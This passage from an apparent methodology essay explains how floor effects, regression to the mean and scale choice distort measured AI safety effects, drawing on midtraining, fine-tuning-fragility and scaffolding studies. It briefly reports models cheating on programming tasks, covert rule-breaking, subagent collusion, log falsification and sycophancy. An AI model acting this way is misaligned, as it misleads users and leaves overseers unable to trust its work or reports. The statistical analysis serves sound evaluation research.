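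Even this bound is somewhat optimistic, because it reflects the sensitivity of the test. An equivalence test with an eleven-point margin would have failed on the run that measured −11.5, whose 90% interval extends to a fall of about 18 points. Eleven points is also a wide range for a model near the floor. If a model refused 95% of harmful requests and responded unsafely to the other 5%, an eleven-point increase would more than triple its unsafe rate, to 16%.

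### Comparing a model with itself

The rest of *Phantom Gains* mostly concerns capability. Xu and colleagues asked whether self-training enables a model to solve problems it never could before. A common statistic, the expansion rate, is the share of problems that the trained model solved at least once, out of those the original model failed in every attempt. They measured it on 60 problems from the AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition, with 128 attempts per problem.

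To see what the statistic would be without any training, they ran the original model twice and treated the second run as the "trained" model. In the first run, the model never solved 25 of the problems. In the second, it solved seven of those 25, giving an expansion rate of 0.280. This is a measured null, a value obtained by comparing an unchanged model with itself.

Even if the model learned nothing, the expected value of this statistic would be above zero, because a problem with no successes in 128 attempts can still be solvable. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has a 28% chance of failing all 128 attempts, and then a 72% chance of at least one success in the next 128. The statistic therefore includes problems that the model failed only through bad luck, and later successes on them look like learning.

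All seven apparent gains were single successes, so requiring at least two reduced the null to exactly zero on that pair of runs. The null was higher on average across more runs. Each of Xu and colleagues' training experiments began with a fresh test of the original model, which gave them eleven tests and 110 ordered pairs to compare. With a threshold of two successes, the null averaged 0.058 over these pairs and reached 0.136 in the worst one. One self-training method had scored 0.048, which would have looked like a small real gain against a null of zero. The null came close to zero only at a threshold of five successes, where it was 0.003.

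The null of zero was itself an estimate from one pair of runs, and the researchers had chosen the threshold to fit that pair. Xu and colleagues found that with four tests of the original model, the estimated null could be anywhere from 0.022 to 0.098, depending on which four they used. It took nine tests for the estimate to stay within 0.02 of the value from all eleven. Deriving the null from probability theory gave too low a value, 0.044 instead of 0.058, because the calculation assumed that a problem with no observed successes could never be solved.

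They solved this by dropping the threshold. They pooled the eleven tests of the original model, for 1,408 attempts at each problem, and used Fisher's exact test to determine whether the trained model's success rate on that problem was higher. A correction for testing 60 problems at once limited the expected share of false detections. To check the method, they left out each of the eleven tests in turn and treated it as the trained model, and the method detected nothing in any of these comparisons. They note that eleven comparisons without a false detection are still compatible with a false detection in up to 24% of such comparisons.

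Pooling the baseline tests also made the method more sensitive. For a problem that the original model never solved, a trained model needed seven successes in 128 attempts to count as a gain over one baseline test, but only two with eleven tests pooled. The original model solved 22 problems no more than five times each in 1,408 attempts. Training on a stronger model's solutions improved 8 to 11 of these, while the self-training methods each improved at most two. On the ten problems that the original model never solved, the difference between training on the stronger model's solutions and majority-vote training was no longer significant.

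*Phantom Gains* also contains an ordinary floor effect. Xu and colleagues had predicted that self-training on majority answers would destroy more existing abilities where the majority was more often wrong. When the model trained on the AIME problems themselves, the majority answer was right less than a third of the time, yet the model lost none of the eight problems it could already solve. Losing just one would have been a loss rate of 12.5%, compared with the 1.2% they measured on an easier set. Xu and colleagues infer that bad training does little damage where a model already fails, but eight problems are too few to show that it is harmless to the abilities a model does have.

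### Why this matters for rare unsafe acts

The same arithmetic applies to rare successes on nearly impossible problems and rare unsafe responses from a nearly safe model. Suppose researchers send a model 400 prompts, five times each, and each response has a 1% chance of being unsafe. About 380 prompts will produce only safe responses. If the researchers repeat the test on the unchanged model, about 19 of those 380 will produce at least one unsafe response. If the researchers had applied an intervention between the two tests, these 19 would look like new failures.

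Judge errors increase the number of prompts that appear to have become unsafe. A judge that catches 90% of unsafe responses and flags 2% of safe ones at random would bring the number to about 47. Comparing the unchanged model with itself captures these errors, as long as the same judge labels both runs. This is an advantage over a calculated null, which includes only the sources of error that someone thought of. The comparison doesn't capture a change in the judge's error rate caused by the intervention, because the unchanged model never produces the altered text.

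A model's responses can vary between runs even when it always chooses its most likely next word, a setting researchers sometimes use in the hope of getting the same response every time. When Xu and colleagues ran the original model this way twice on 200 mathematics problems, it solved nine problems only in the first run and six only in the second. Much of this variation arises because servers process several requests together, which can slightly alter the calculations. In a separate check, sending requests one at a time reduced the share of changed results from 8% to 2%. If safety labels changed equally often, even 2% would exceed many of the unsafe rates that researchers want to compare.

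Studies with several interventions can often get measured nulls without running extra tests, because each intervention starts with a test of the same original model. Researchers lose this information when they keep those tests separate. For example, Ye and colleagues' requirement of at least three responses above zero is also a threshold, and repeated tests of the untuned model would show how often it produces a false effect.

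### Does a floor explain OpenAI's null result?

Measured nulls guard against false effects, but a false "no effect" is harder to recognize. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) shows why. It trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI behaviour. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems reduced the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%. The starting score of 45% left ample room for improvement.

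OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the idea on a model about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini. Midtraining is an extra stage between a model's general training on text and its training on specific tasks. One copy was trained on about 230,000 documents in which AI systems behave well, another on the same number in which they behave badly, and a third skipped midtraining. All three then learned to reason about mathematics, code and other questions.

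On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models finished in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller than those Tice and colleagues found, and all the scores were much higher. A ceiling effect could explain part of the difference in gaps. Tice and colleagues' models chose the aligned answer about 60% of the time after bad examples and 75% after good ones, an odds ratio of 2. Starting from 90%, the same odds ratio would give 94.7%, a gap of about five points instead of 15.

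The agentic tests, in which a model acts over several steps, produced the null result. Some, from the safety organization Apollo Research, measured covert rule-breaking. Others were programming tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. The three models' average scores across all the tests did not differ significantly.

OpenAI published the scores as charts and didn't state the baseline rates in the text, so a floor effect remains possible on individual tests, but it is unlikely to explain the whole result. The models had received no safety training that might have pushed their unsafe rates towards zero, and many models cheat on the programming tasks. The scores also varied with training. The model that had read good examples scored best on two of the tests, Subagent Collusion and Log Falsification, and worst on another, Long Document Verification. Further reinforcement learning, in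 which a model learns from rewards, affected the agentic scores more than the choice of documents did. None of this could happen if the unsafe rate were at its floor on every test.

An average can still hide effects. If half of the tests were at a floor and midtraining improved the others by ten points, the average would improve by only five. Gains on some tests can also cancel losses on others. "Not significantly different" means only that OpenAI detected no effect. To claim that any effect is negligible, OpenAI would need to define the largest effect it considers negligible and run an equivalence test against that margin, preferably for each test separately. OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary and limits its conclusion to this model and this kind of midtraining.

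Later training may have overridden the midtraining. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had models choose crews for trading ships, either by following a charter of rules or by maximizing profit. One model was midtrained on the charter, then trained further on examples where both motives led to the same choice. It followed the charter 90% of the time when the motives conflicted, but this rate fell to 13% when 2% of the later training examples favored profit instead. In another experiment, midtraining on the charter raised charter-following by 34% over a control model when the later training used worked examples, but by only 8% when it used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. These effects shrank or disappeared even though they started far from the floor.

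Baines and colleagues also found a case where a ceiling hid an effect. For five of the charter's seven rules, the later training included direct examples, and models followed them almost perfectly with or without midtraining. On the two rules without examples, midtraining raised one model's score from 19% to 53%. Testing only the five rules with examples would have suggested that midtraining had no effect.

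Agentic tests can detect an improvement. Combining another form of midtraining with training on examples of aligned behaviour substantially reduced misalignment in Anthropic's agentic tests. The combination also did better than training on the examples alone, at every amount of example data Anthropic tried.

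## Why an intervention near the floor can seem only to harm or only to help

When a harmful intervention raises a model's unsafe rate a lot and a helpful one barely lowers it, the scale alone could be responsible. The argument from limited room goes like this:

1. An unsafe rate can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%.
2. The model's baseline unsafe rate is close to 0%.
3. The closer a rate is to a bound, the less a push of a given strength moves it towards that bound.
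4. Two interventions of equal strength in opposite directions therefore change the rate by unequal amounts, and the harmful one looks stronger.

Premise 1 is true by definition, although the judge's false alarms may keep the lowest measurable rate above zero. The baseline shows whether premise 2 holds. Premise 3 is easy to overlook, but the argument fails without it. If one intervention added one percentage point and another subtracted one, a model at 2% would move to 3% or 1%, and the two interventions would look equally strong despite the nearby floor.

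### Equal pushes in log-odds

Premise 3 holds if an intervention adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. If the unsafe rate is 2%, adding one unit raises it to 5.3%, and subtracting one unit lowers it to 0.7%. In percentage points, the harm is about two and a half times as large as the benefit, even though the two changes in log-odds are the same size.

| Baseline unsafe rate | One unit up | One unit down | Rise in points | Fall in points | Rise ÷ fall |
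|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| 2% | 5.3% | 0.7% | 3.3 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 23.2% | 3.9% | 13.2 | 6.1 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 73.1% | 26.9% | 23.1 | 23.1 | 1.0 |
| 98% | 99.3% | 94.7% | 1.3 | 3.3 | 0.4 |

At 50% the two changes are equal, and at 98% the same pair of interventions seems mostly to help. The baseline can explain only a limited imbalance. As it approaches zero, the ratio of the larger change to the smaller approaches e (about 2.7) for pushes of one unit and e² (about 7.4) for pushes of two. If a harmful intervention looks twenty times as strong as a helpful one, either the pushes were very strong or something besides the baseline is contributing to the difference.

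Significance testing can make an intervention that seems mostly harmful seem only harmful. In a test of 400 requests with a 2% baseline, the upward push would raise the number of unsafe responses from about 8 to 21, and the downward push would lower it to 3. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the rise and 0.2 for the fall, so a report that lists only significant effects would include only the rise.

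Whether real interventions act on log-odds is an empirical question, and the best evidence comes from activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activations. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements typical of a persona, such as a psychopathic one. They varied the strength of the steering vector, m, and the number of example answers in the prompt, N, and fitted this formula to the probability of an answer that matched the persona:

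log-odds = a × m + b + γ × N^(1−α)

Here a, b, γ and α are constants estimated from the data. Each extra unit of steering adds the same amount, a, to the log-odds, whatever the starting point. On held-out data, the predicted probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured ones. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for the constant increase. In a simplified model, steering multiplies the probability of each possible next word by an exponential factor, so the log-odds between any two words shift in proportion to the steering strength.

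This only works within a range. Bigelow and colleagues found that the pattern doesn't hold under very strong steering, and that steering had no clear effect on some other models. Fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, may not follow the formula at all.

An unsafe rate is also an average over many prompts. A model at 2% might be unsafe 20% of the time on a tenth of the prompts and never on the rest. If an intervention shifts the log-odds by one unit on each of the risky prompts, the overall rate rises to 4.0% or falls to 0.8%, and harm looks 1.8 times as large as benefit, instead of 2.6 times as it would if every prompt had the same 2% risk. If the model is always unsafe on 2% of the prompts and never on the others, a moderate intervention in either direction doesn't change the rate.

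### Limited room in real data

In *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, Zhang and Long (2026) reanalysed 7,554 public runs of SkillsBench, which measures whether coding agents do better on a task when they have a "skill", a folder of instructions and scripts for that kind of work. The runs covered 1,421 agent-task combinations, each with up to three runs with the skill and three without. The score was higher with the skill in 547 combinations and lower in 169, a ratio of about three to one.

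However, 823 combinations had scored zero without the skill, so they could not fall, and 259 had a perfect score, so they could not rise. Among the 339 that could move either way, 182 rose and 103 fell, a ratio of less than two to one.

The skills still seem to help. Zhang and Long calculated that if the skills had no effect, noise alone would produce about 328 falls and 333 rises. The real data had far fewer falls and far more rises. The two expected counts are nearly equal, which means the bounds don't create an imbalance when an intervention does nothing, though they do distort the apparent size of real effects.

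Medical trials have the same difficulty. *Longitudinal randomised controlled trials in rehabilitation post-stroke* describes a scale on which a lower score means better physical functioning. Among patients in the middle of the scale, the estimated treatment effect was −0.107. When the analysis also included patients who had started in better condition, some of them already at the best possible score, it shrank to −0.019. (The standard errors were about 0.065, so this is an illustration more than a finding.)

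### Regression to the mean

A false asymmetry can also appear when an intervention does nothing. A very low score usually reflects some luck as well as a low true rate. The luck is unlikely to repeat, so the next score tends to be closer to the average. This effect is called regression to the mean.

Suppose 20 models all have a true unsafe rate of 2%. On a test of 400 requests, each gives about 8 unsafe responses on average, but the lowest of the 20 counts is typically about 3. A researcher who wants a "very safe" model picks that one, applies an intervention that has no effect, and tests again. The expected result is 2%, so the intervention seems to have raised the unsafe rate from 0.8% to 2%. If the researcher instead picks the model with the highest count, typically about 14, the same intervention seems to lower the rate from 3.5% to 2%.

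Zhang and Long found this problem in rules that use an agent's score without a skill to decide whether to load the skill. When replayed on recorded runs, the rules seemed to raise scores by 2 to 3 percentage points. When Zhang and Long randomly shuffled the labels "with skill" and "without skill", which removes any real effect, the rules still seemed to gain 4 to 7 points, because they keep lucky high scores and replace unlucky low ones. The rules produced no significant improvement on runs that had not been used to make the decisions.

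Test items also regress. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) gave 2,000 exam questions to Llama 3 and its successor, Llama 3.1, ten times each. Llama 3.1 did reliably better on 163 of the questions that Llama 3 rarely answered correctly, and worse on none. It did worse on 105 of the questions that Llama 3 nearly always answered correctly, and better on none.

Cacioli attributes this to regression toward the middle, but the analysis would have produced part of the pattern anyway. A question's score had to change by about 17 points to count, and a question that the model got right once in ten tries can lose only 10 points. Cacioli also excluded questions that both models always got wrong, so every remaining question that started at zero had improved at least slightly. Regression also doesn't explain why Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and better at law, while a newer version of another model,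 Qwen, did the reverse.

The simplest protection against regression to the mean is to retest the chosen models before the intervention and use only the second result as the baseline. An untreated copy, tested at the same times as the treated one, also works because its score regresses just as much. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that without a comparison group, regression is easy to mistake for the effect of a programme.

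Correcting the numbers afterwards is riskier. *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (2025) points out that plotting each subject's change against its starting value gives a negative slope even when the intervention affects every subject equally. The usual correction requires an estimate of the measurement error, which studies with only two measurements per subject rarely have, and it gives wrong results when the intervention affects some subjects more than others.

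### Interventions that make answers more random

Some interventions damage a model's ability to answer at all. If a safety test offers two options, one safe and one unsafe, a model that picks at random will choose the unsafe one 50% of the time. Any added randomness therefore moves the score towards 50%.

Suppose one intervention raises the log-odds of the same model at 2% by one unit and another lowers them by one, but this time both also turn a tenth of its answers into coin flips. The measured rate becomes 0.9 × 5.3% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.7% with the harmful intervention and 0.9 × 0.7% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.7% with the helpful one. Both seem to harm the model, although the helpful one made its deliberate choices safer. Turning only about 2.5% of the answers into coin flips would cancel the whole benefit.

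For a model that starts at 98%, both interventions would seem to help, with final rates of 94.3% and 90.3%.

When the model writes its own answers, randomness usually moves the unsafe rate in the opposite direction, towards zero or the judge's false-alarm rate, because garbled text rarely helps anyone commit a crime. An intervention that damages the model can therefore look like a safety improvement.

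Tice and colleagues gave their models a personality test in which two of the four options for each question indicate a high level of a trait, so random answers would score 50%. A model trained on text with most discussion of AI removed scored higher on undesirable traits such as narcissism than a model trained on unfiltered text. They suggest that the first model had learned little about how an AI system should behave and was answering closer to chance.

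### An asymmetry that limited room can't explain

The main experiment in *Alignment Pretraining* is a useful contrast because its baseline was near the middle of the scale. Tice and colleagues trained models from scratch on 500 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from the web, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They trained one model on this data alone. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes decision. The AI behaves badly in one set of documents and well in the other.

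They then asked each model 4,174 questions. Each question describes a situation, such as designing a successor AI, and offers one aligned and one misaligned action. The unsafe rate here is the share of misaligned choices, averaged over eight ways of presenting the question, with the options in both orders.

On the 2,671 questions that had matching documents written for them, the model without added documents chose the misaligned action 44.7% of the time. Documents about misaligned AI raised this to 50.8%, and documents about aligned AI lowered it to 9.2%. On the other 1,503 questions, documents about misaligned AI barely changed the rate, from 39.6% to 40.1%, while those about aligned AI lowered it to 5.9%.

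A rate of 44.7% can rise by about 55 points or fall by about 45, so limited room should, if anything, have made the harm (the rise) look slightly larger. Instead, the fall was 35.5 points and the rise 6.1. In log-odds, the fall is 2.08 and the rise 0.24, which increases the ratio of fall to rise from about 6 to more than 8.

The effect also depended on when the documents appeared in training. Tice and colleagues trained further versions with the documents included only during midtraining, or only in a short extra stage at the end.

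| When the models read the documents | Rate after misaligned documents | Rate after aligned documents | Changes in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout training | 50.8% | 9.2% | +0.24 and −2.08 |
| During midtraining only | 67.2% | 6.0% | +0.93 and −2.54 |
| In an extra stage at the end | 73.5% | 0.9% | +1.23 and −4.49 |

Near the floor, measuring effects in percentage points can hide a real asymmetry as well as create a false one. In the last row, the rise of 28.8 points and the fall of 43.8 look fairly balanced, but the fall covered almost all of the available range, and in log-odds it is more than three times the rise.

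If the misaligned documents only made the answers more random, that could explain the 50.8% in the first row, which is almost exactly chance, but not the rates of 67.2% and 73.5%. The number of documents doesn't explain the results either, since each question had about 2,800 of either kind.

A more plausible explanation is that the models' web training data already included many accounts of misbehaving AI, so adding more had little effect, while detailed accounts of AI behaving well under pressure were new. When Tice and colleagues filtered out text about AI without adding any, the unsafe rate fell from 44.7% to 30.9%, which suggests that ordinary web text pushes models towards misaligned answers. A direct test would be to add the misaligned documents to the filtered text and see whether their effect grows.

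The two sets of documents may also have taught different things. Many of the aligned documents describe an AI that considers the misaligned action and rejects it, so they cover both options.

Some of the results remain unexplained. The model trained on misaligned documents throughout became less misaligned early in midtraining, even though the rate of those documents had not changed. After all the models received the same safety and instruction training, this model chose the misaligned action 20.9% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, compared with 33.5% for the baseline model, which received no extra documents. When the misaligned documents came late, the rate was about 42%, so the same kind of text could leave a model safer or less safe than the baseline.

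Each condition had only one training run, and the questions are simple choices that don't show what a model would do as an agent. Still, for these models it was easier to reduce misaligned choices than to increase them.

### Checking a claim that safety is "easier to break than to build"

A reader can check such a claim in six steps:

1. Find the baseline rate and work out how far it could move in each direction.
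2. Convert both changes to log-odds. If a rate is zero, use the upper end of its confidence interval, which gives the smallest change the data support.
3. Compare the interventions themselves. They should use similar amounts of data, the same training method and the same stage of training.
4. Ask whether anyone chose the model or the items because of the scores that now serve as the baseline.
5. Work out what random answers would score, and whether the rate moved towards that value.
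6. Look for a mirror-image test, in which two models start near opposite ends of the scale and researchers push each towards the other end.

Baines and colleagues ran a mirror-image test with their trading-ship models. Besides the charter-following model, whose rate fell from 90% to 13%, they midtrained one to maximize profit. It chose the profitable crew 92% of the time, but only 46% when 2% of its later training examples favored the charter. In log-odds, the charter-following model fell by 4.1 units and the profit-maximizing model by 2.6. The two models had almost equal room to fall and received equal doses, so the charter really was easier to override, perhaps because choosing the cheapest crew is a simpler rule to learn.

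In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied why safety training is so easy to undo. They gave Llama 3.1 8B two versions of extra safety training, and both resulting models had an unsafe rate of 0% on a set of harmful requests. After further training on 100 ordinary, harmless examples, the rates rose to 59.6% and 85.7%.

With a baseline of zero, the test could not have registered an improvement. But a floor doesn't inflate a rise, so a jump of 60 to 86 points needs a real cause. In the model without the extra safety training, the rate of harmful responses rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, or 3.8 units of log-odds. The same 100 examples lowered the accuracy of a version trained on science questions from 90.9% to 77.4%, or only 1.1 units. Random answers probably don't explain the rise, because the model had to write its own responses and garbled ones would seldom count as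 harmful.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proposes a mechanism for this kind of fragility, in which early updates from harmless training barely affect the directions in the model's weights that matter for safety, but later updates drift into them. The training method matters too. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged, the unsafe rate of the model that had started at 6.2% fell to 2.4%.

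These results show that safety training can be easy to break. They are weaker evidence that safety is harder to build than to break, because repair took fewer examples than damage. Ten safety examples brought the unsafe rate back to 0% after the 100 ordinary ones, and 50 were enough after 5,000. That comparison isn't fair either, since the safety examples targeted the behaviour and the ordinary ones didn't. Repairing a model is also easier than making it safe initially if, as Guo and colleagues argue, the model keeps most of what it learned about harmful requests. Starting each response with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut one model's unsafe rate from 85.7% to 34.9% without any training.

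## Comparing weak and strong models on a bounded scale

Suppose researchers give the same safety training to a weak model and a strong one. The weak model's unsafe rate falls from 40% to 25%, a drop of 15 percentage points, and the strong model's falls from 4% to 2%, a drop of 2 points. The odds of an unsafe response fall from 0.67 to 0.33 for the weak model and from 0.042 to 0.020 for the strong one, so the odds ratio is about 0.5 for both. The weak model's larger drop in percentage points therefore does not by itself show that the training affects weak models more.

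| Summary | Weak model (40% to 25%) | Strong model (4% to 2%) | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in points | −15 | −2 | weak model |
| Ratio of unsafe rates | 0.63 | 0.51 | strong model |
| Ratio of safe rates | 1.25 | 1.02 | weak model |
| Odds ratio | 0.5 | 0.5 | neither |

The two ratios disagree because relative changes depend on which rate the researchers report.

So the claim that the intervention affects weak models more can be true on one scale and false on another. But some comparisons between models give the same result on every scale, and psychologists worked out how to recognize them decades ago.

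### Removable and crossover interactions

When the effect of an intervention differs between two groups, statisticians call the difference an interaction. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) describes a memory experiment in which people study some material under one of two conditions and try to recall it after 5 or 20 seconds. Recall drops more in the second condition, so an experimenter might conclude that people in that condition forget faster.

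Forgetting, however, is a loss of information from memory, and the experimenter observes only the share of correct answers. Loftus drew four possible curves relating the two, and on all of them more information means more correct answers. The same four data points lead to different conclusions depending on the curve. People lose information faster in the second condition on two of the curves, equally fast in both conditions on the third, and faster in the first condition on the fourth.

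An interaction of this kind is removable, meaning it disappears when the scores are converted to another scale that keeps their order. The reverse can also happen, with equal effects on one scale becoming unequal on another. In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) give an example that they credit to Loftus. On a 100-kilometre trip, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while the same 10 km/h increase from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14.

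The interaction in the example at the start of this section is removable because it disappears in log-odds. An interaction is not removable if the intervention raises one model's rate and lowers the other's, because a change of scale that keeps the order of the scores can change the size of a rise but can't turn it into a fall. This is an example of what Loftus calls a crossover interaction, in which the order of two conditions depends on the group.

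The name "crossover" comes from line plots and can be misleading. Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that the same four numbers can be plotted in two ways, depending on which factor is on the horizontal axis. The lines may cross in only one of the plots, so someone who looks at just one can miss a crossover.

In borderline cases, the lines touch without crossing because the intervention has no effect on one group. No change of scale can remove such an interaction if that effect is exactly zero, but a non-significant result can't show that it is. Wagenmakers and colleagues warn especially about conditions that are too easy or too hard, where small differences are difficult to detect. If an intervention lowers one model's unsafe rate from 40% to 25% and another model stays at 0%, the second model may have changed in a way that the test could not detect. Loftus's argument assumes that no rate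 is exactly 0 or 1.

Some further comparisons are possible if the general shape of the curve is known. Near the floor, an intervention of a given strength usually changes a lower rate by fewer points than a higher one, so if the model with the lower rate changes by more points, the scale can't explain the difference. For example, if one model's unsafe rate falls from 4% to 1% and another's from 40% to 38%, the first has changed more in both points and log-odds. Loftus derived rules like this for several families of curves.

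Few researchers seem to account for removable interactions. Wagenmakers and colleagues asked 100 people, mostly psychology students and professors, to judge conclusions drawn from made-up experiments, and only four recognized the removable interaction as such. They also examined 66 significant interactions from one year of the journal *Psychology and Aging* and classified four as clearly nonremovable. None of the 14 introductory statistics textbooks they checked mentioned the problem.

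### How a badly matched test creates a false interaction

The difficulty of a test can produce a removable interaction by itself. Embretson (1996), in *Item Response Theory Models and Spurious Interaction Effects in Factorial ANOVA Designs*, calculated total test scores for groups whose underlying abilities showed no interaction. The total scores often showed one, and its direction and size depended on the test's difficulty.

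Suppose the log-odds of a correct answer equal the group's ability minus the question's difficulty. A weak group has an ability of −1, a strong group has an ability of +1, and training raises each group's ability by exactly 1.

| Difficulty of the questions | Weak group | Strong group | Gain in points, weak and strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (too easy) | 88.1% to 95.3% | 98.2% to 99.3% | 7.2 and 1.1 |
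| 0.5 (well matched) | 18.2% to 37.8% | 62.2% to 81.8% | 19.5 and 19.5 |
| 3 (too hard) | 1.8% to 4.7% | 11.9% to 26.9% | 2.9 and 15.0 |

The training seems to help the weak group more than six times as much as the strong group on the easy test, but the strong group five times as much as the weak group on the hard test. Only the middle test, whose difficulty is halfway between the two groups' average abilities, shows equal gains.

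Safety tests can be mismatched in the same way. If a benchmark contains only blatantly harmful requests, a model that already refuses nearly all of them has almost no room to improve its score, so an intervention seems to help a less safe model far more. With subtler requests, the order could reverse. A claim that an intervention helps one kind of model more should therefore hold on both easier and harder items before anyone generalizes from it.

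As a remedy, Embretson proposes estimating each test-taker's latent ability with a statistical model and comparing those estimates instead of total scores. This helps if the statistical model is right. The conclusion is about ability as that model defines it, and a different statistical model could lead to a different conclusion.

### Choosing an effect measure

Log-odds have no floor, but percentage points measure more directly how much harm people suffer, which many safety decisions depend on. In the opening example, the odds ratios are equal, but out of 1,000 harmful requests, training prevents 150 unsafe responses from the weak model and 20 from the strong one. A company that can afford to train only one of them, and expects equal numbers of harmful requests to both, should train the weak model.

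Even percentage points are only a proxy for harm. If the strong model receives ten times as many harmful requests, training it prevents 200 unsafe responses for every 150 that training the weak model prevents. An unsafe response from a strong model may also do more damage, because its instructions are more likely to work.

A reviewer had objected that it is useful to know whether older people forget more than younger people over a week, whatever the scale. Wagenmakers and colleagues agreed, and said their criticism applies only when someone uses observed scores to draw conclusions about the underlying process. Similarly, a difference in points can settle whether training prevents more unsafe responses from weak models than from strong ones, because that is a question about counts, but the claim that weak models are easier to make safe is about the models' dispositions and needs more support.

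Log-odds aren't automatically the right scale for dispositions either, because they fit only one idea of how a model produces unsafe responses. Another common idea is that a tendency varies from response to response along a bell curve, and a response is unsafe when the tendency crosses a threshold. On that scale, the training moves the weak model by 0.42 standard deviations and the strong one by 0.29, so the weak model has changed more after all. Bigelow and colleagues found that activation steering shifts log-odds by a constant amount per unit of strength, which supports using log-odds for steering, but there is no such evidence for most interventions.

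Ratios and odds ratios also have practical drawbacks:

- Ratios can get very large near the floor. A rate of 2.7% can rise to 37 times its value before it reaches 100%, while a rate of 30% can only slightly more than triple.
- Odds ratios don't average neatly. If the two models in the example answer equal numbers of requests, their combined unsafe rate falls from 22% to 13.5%, an odds ratio of 0.55, even though it is 0.5 for each model separately.

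Reporting the rates before and after is therefore sensible, because readers can calculate any measure they need from them. If the effect is larger on the weak model in both percentage points and log-odds, the claim is fairly robust. If the two measures give different answers, the interaction is removable, and researchers should say which scale their conclusion depends on.

Wagenmakers and colleagues also suggest changing the experiment so that the groups are matched first. Researchers could choose easier items for one model and harder ones for the other, so that both start at about the same rate, and then apply the intervention. If the rates then differ, a difference in starting rates can't be the reason. Matching works best away from the floor, since two models that both score 0% may not actually be matched.

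### One scaffold with opposite effects

David Gringras's *Safety Under Scaffolding* contains comparisons of both kinds, some that depend on the scale and some that don't. The study tested six leading models in their February 2026 versions: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. None of them is weak, but on some benchmarks their safe rates differ widely. Each model answered the test items directly and through three scaffolds:

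- ReAct lets the model alternate between reasoning and simple tools, namely a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad.
- The multi-agent scaffold has a second copy of the model criticize the first answer, which the first copy may then revise once.
- Map-reduce has the model split the question into sub-questions, answers each in a separate call, and combines the results in a final call.

The comparison used 2,617 items from four sources. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. A mix of requests from XSTest and OR-Bench tests whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones that sound harmful. The last 500 items test sycophancy by asking for an opinion after a user has made their views clear. Software extracted the answers to the multiple-choice items, and another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the responses to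 the XSTest and OR-Bench requests.

Six models, four setups and 2,617 items make 62,808 responses, of which Gringras analysed 60,112. Most of the rest were Gemini's answers to the sycophancy items, which Gringras excluded because they had come from an older version of Gemini by mistake.

Across all models and benchmarks, map-reduce lowered the safe rate from 75.9% with direct questions to 68.6%, a fall of 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered it by only 0.8 points. The odds ratio for map-reduce was 0.64 after adjusting for model and benchmark. The two pooled rates alone give 0.69, because the odds ratio from pooled rates generally doesn't equal the average of the odds ratios within each group.

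The 7.3-point fall combines very different results. Map-reduce lowered the safe rate by 19.3 points on TruthfulQA and about 8 points on BBQ, raised it by about 8 points on the XSTest and OR-Bench requests, and hardly changed it on the sycophancy items.

Some of the decline probably doesn't reflect less safe behaviour. When the model splits up a multiple-choice question, the calls that answer the sub-questions rarely include the answer options. Gringras restored the options for 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA items and retested five models. Four of them recovered between 40% and 91% of their loss, but Llama 4 recovered none of its 7.5-point loss.

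On the sycophancy items, the pooled change was a rise of 0.4 points, which was not significant. The individual models behaved quite differently:

| Model | Safe rate, direct | Safe rate, map-reduce | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 | −0.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 | +0.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 | −0.19 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 | +0.05 |
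| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 | +1.23 |

Opus became much more sycophantic, while Llama 4 became much less sycophantic. This is a crossover interaction, so it remains under any change of scale that preserves the order of the scores. A floor could have hidden part of a fall in Llama 4's safe rate, but it can't turn a fall into a rise, so it can't explain why the two models moved in opposite directions.

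One of the two plots is also misleading in this case. With the two setups on the horizontal axis, the lines for Opus and Llama 4 approach each other without crossing, because Opus still has a slightly higher safe rate under map-reduce. The lines for direct questions and map-reduce do cross when the models are on the horizontal axis instead.

The average effect of map-reduce on these two models is much less certain than the difference between them. In points, the average effect is a rise of 1.0, but it would be a fall if the scores were squared, which keeps their order. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014) extended Loftus's argument to such cases in *Buy three but get only two*. An experiment with two groups and two conditions has three effects to estimate: the average difference between the groups, the average difference between the conditions, and the interaction. They argue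 that the smallest of the three can never be interpreted independently of the scale. For Opus and Llama 4, the smallest is the average effect of map-reduce, so whether map-reduce reduces sycophancy on average across these two models depends on the scale.

### Did map-reduce pull every score toward one level?

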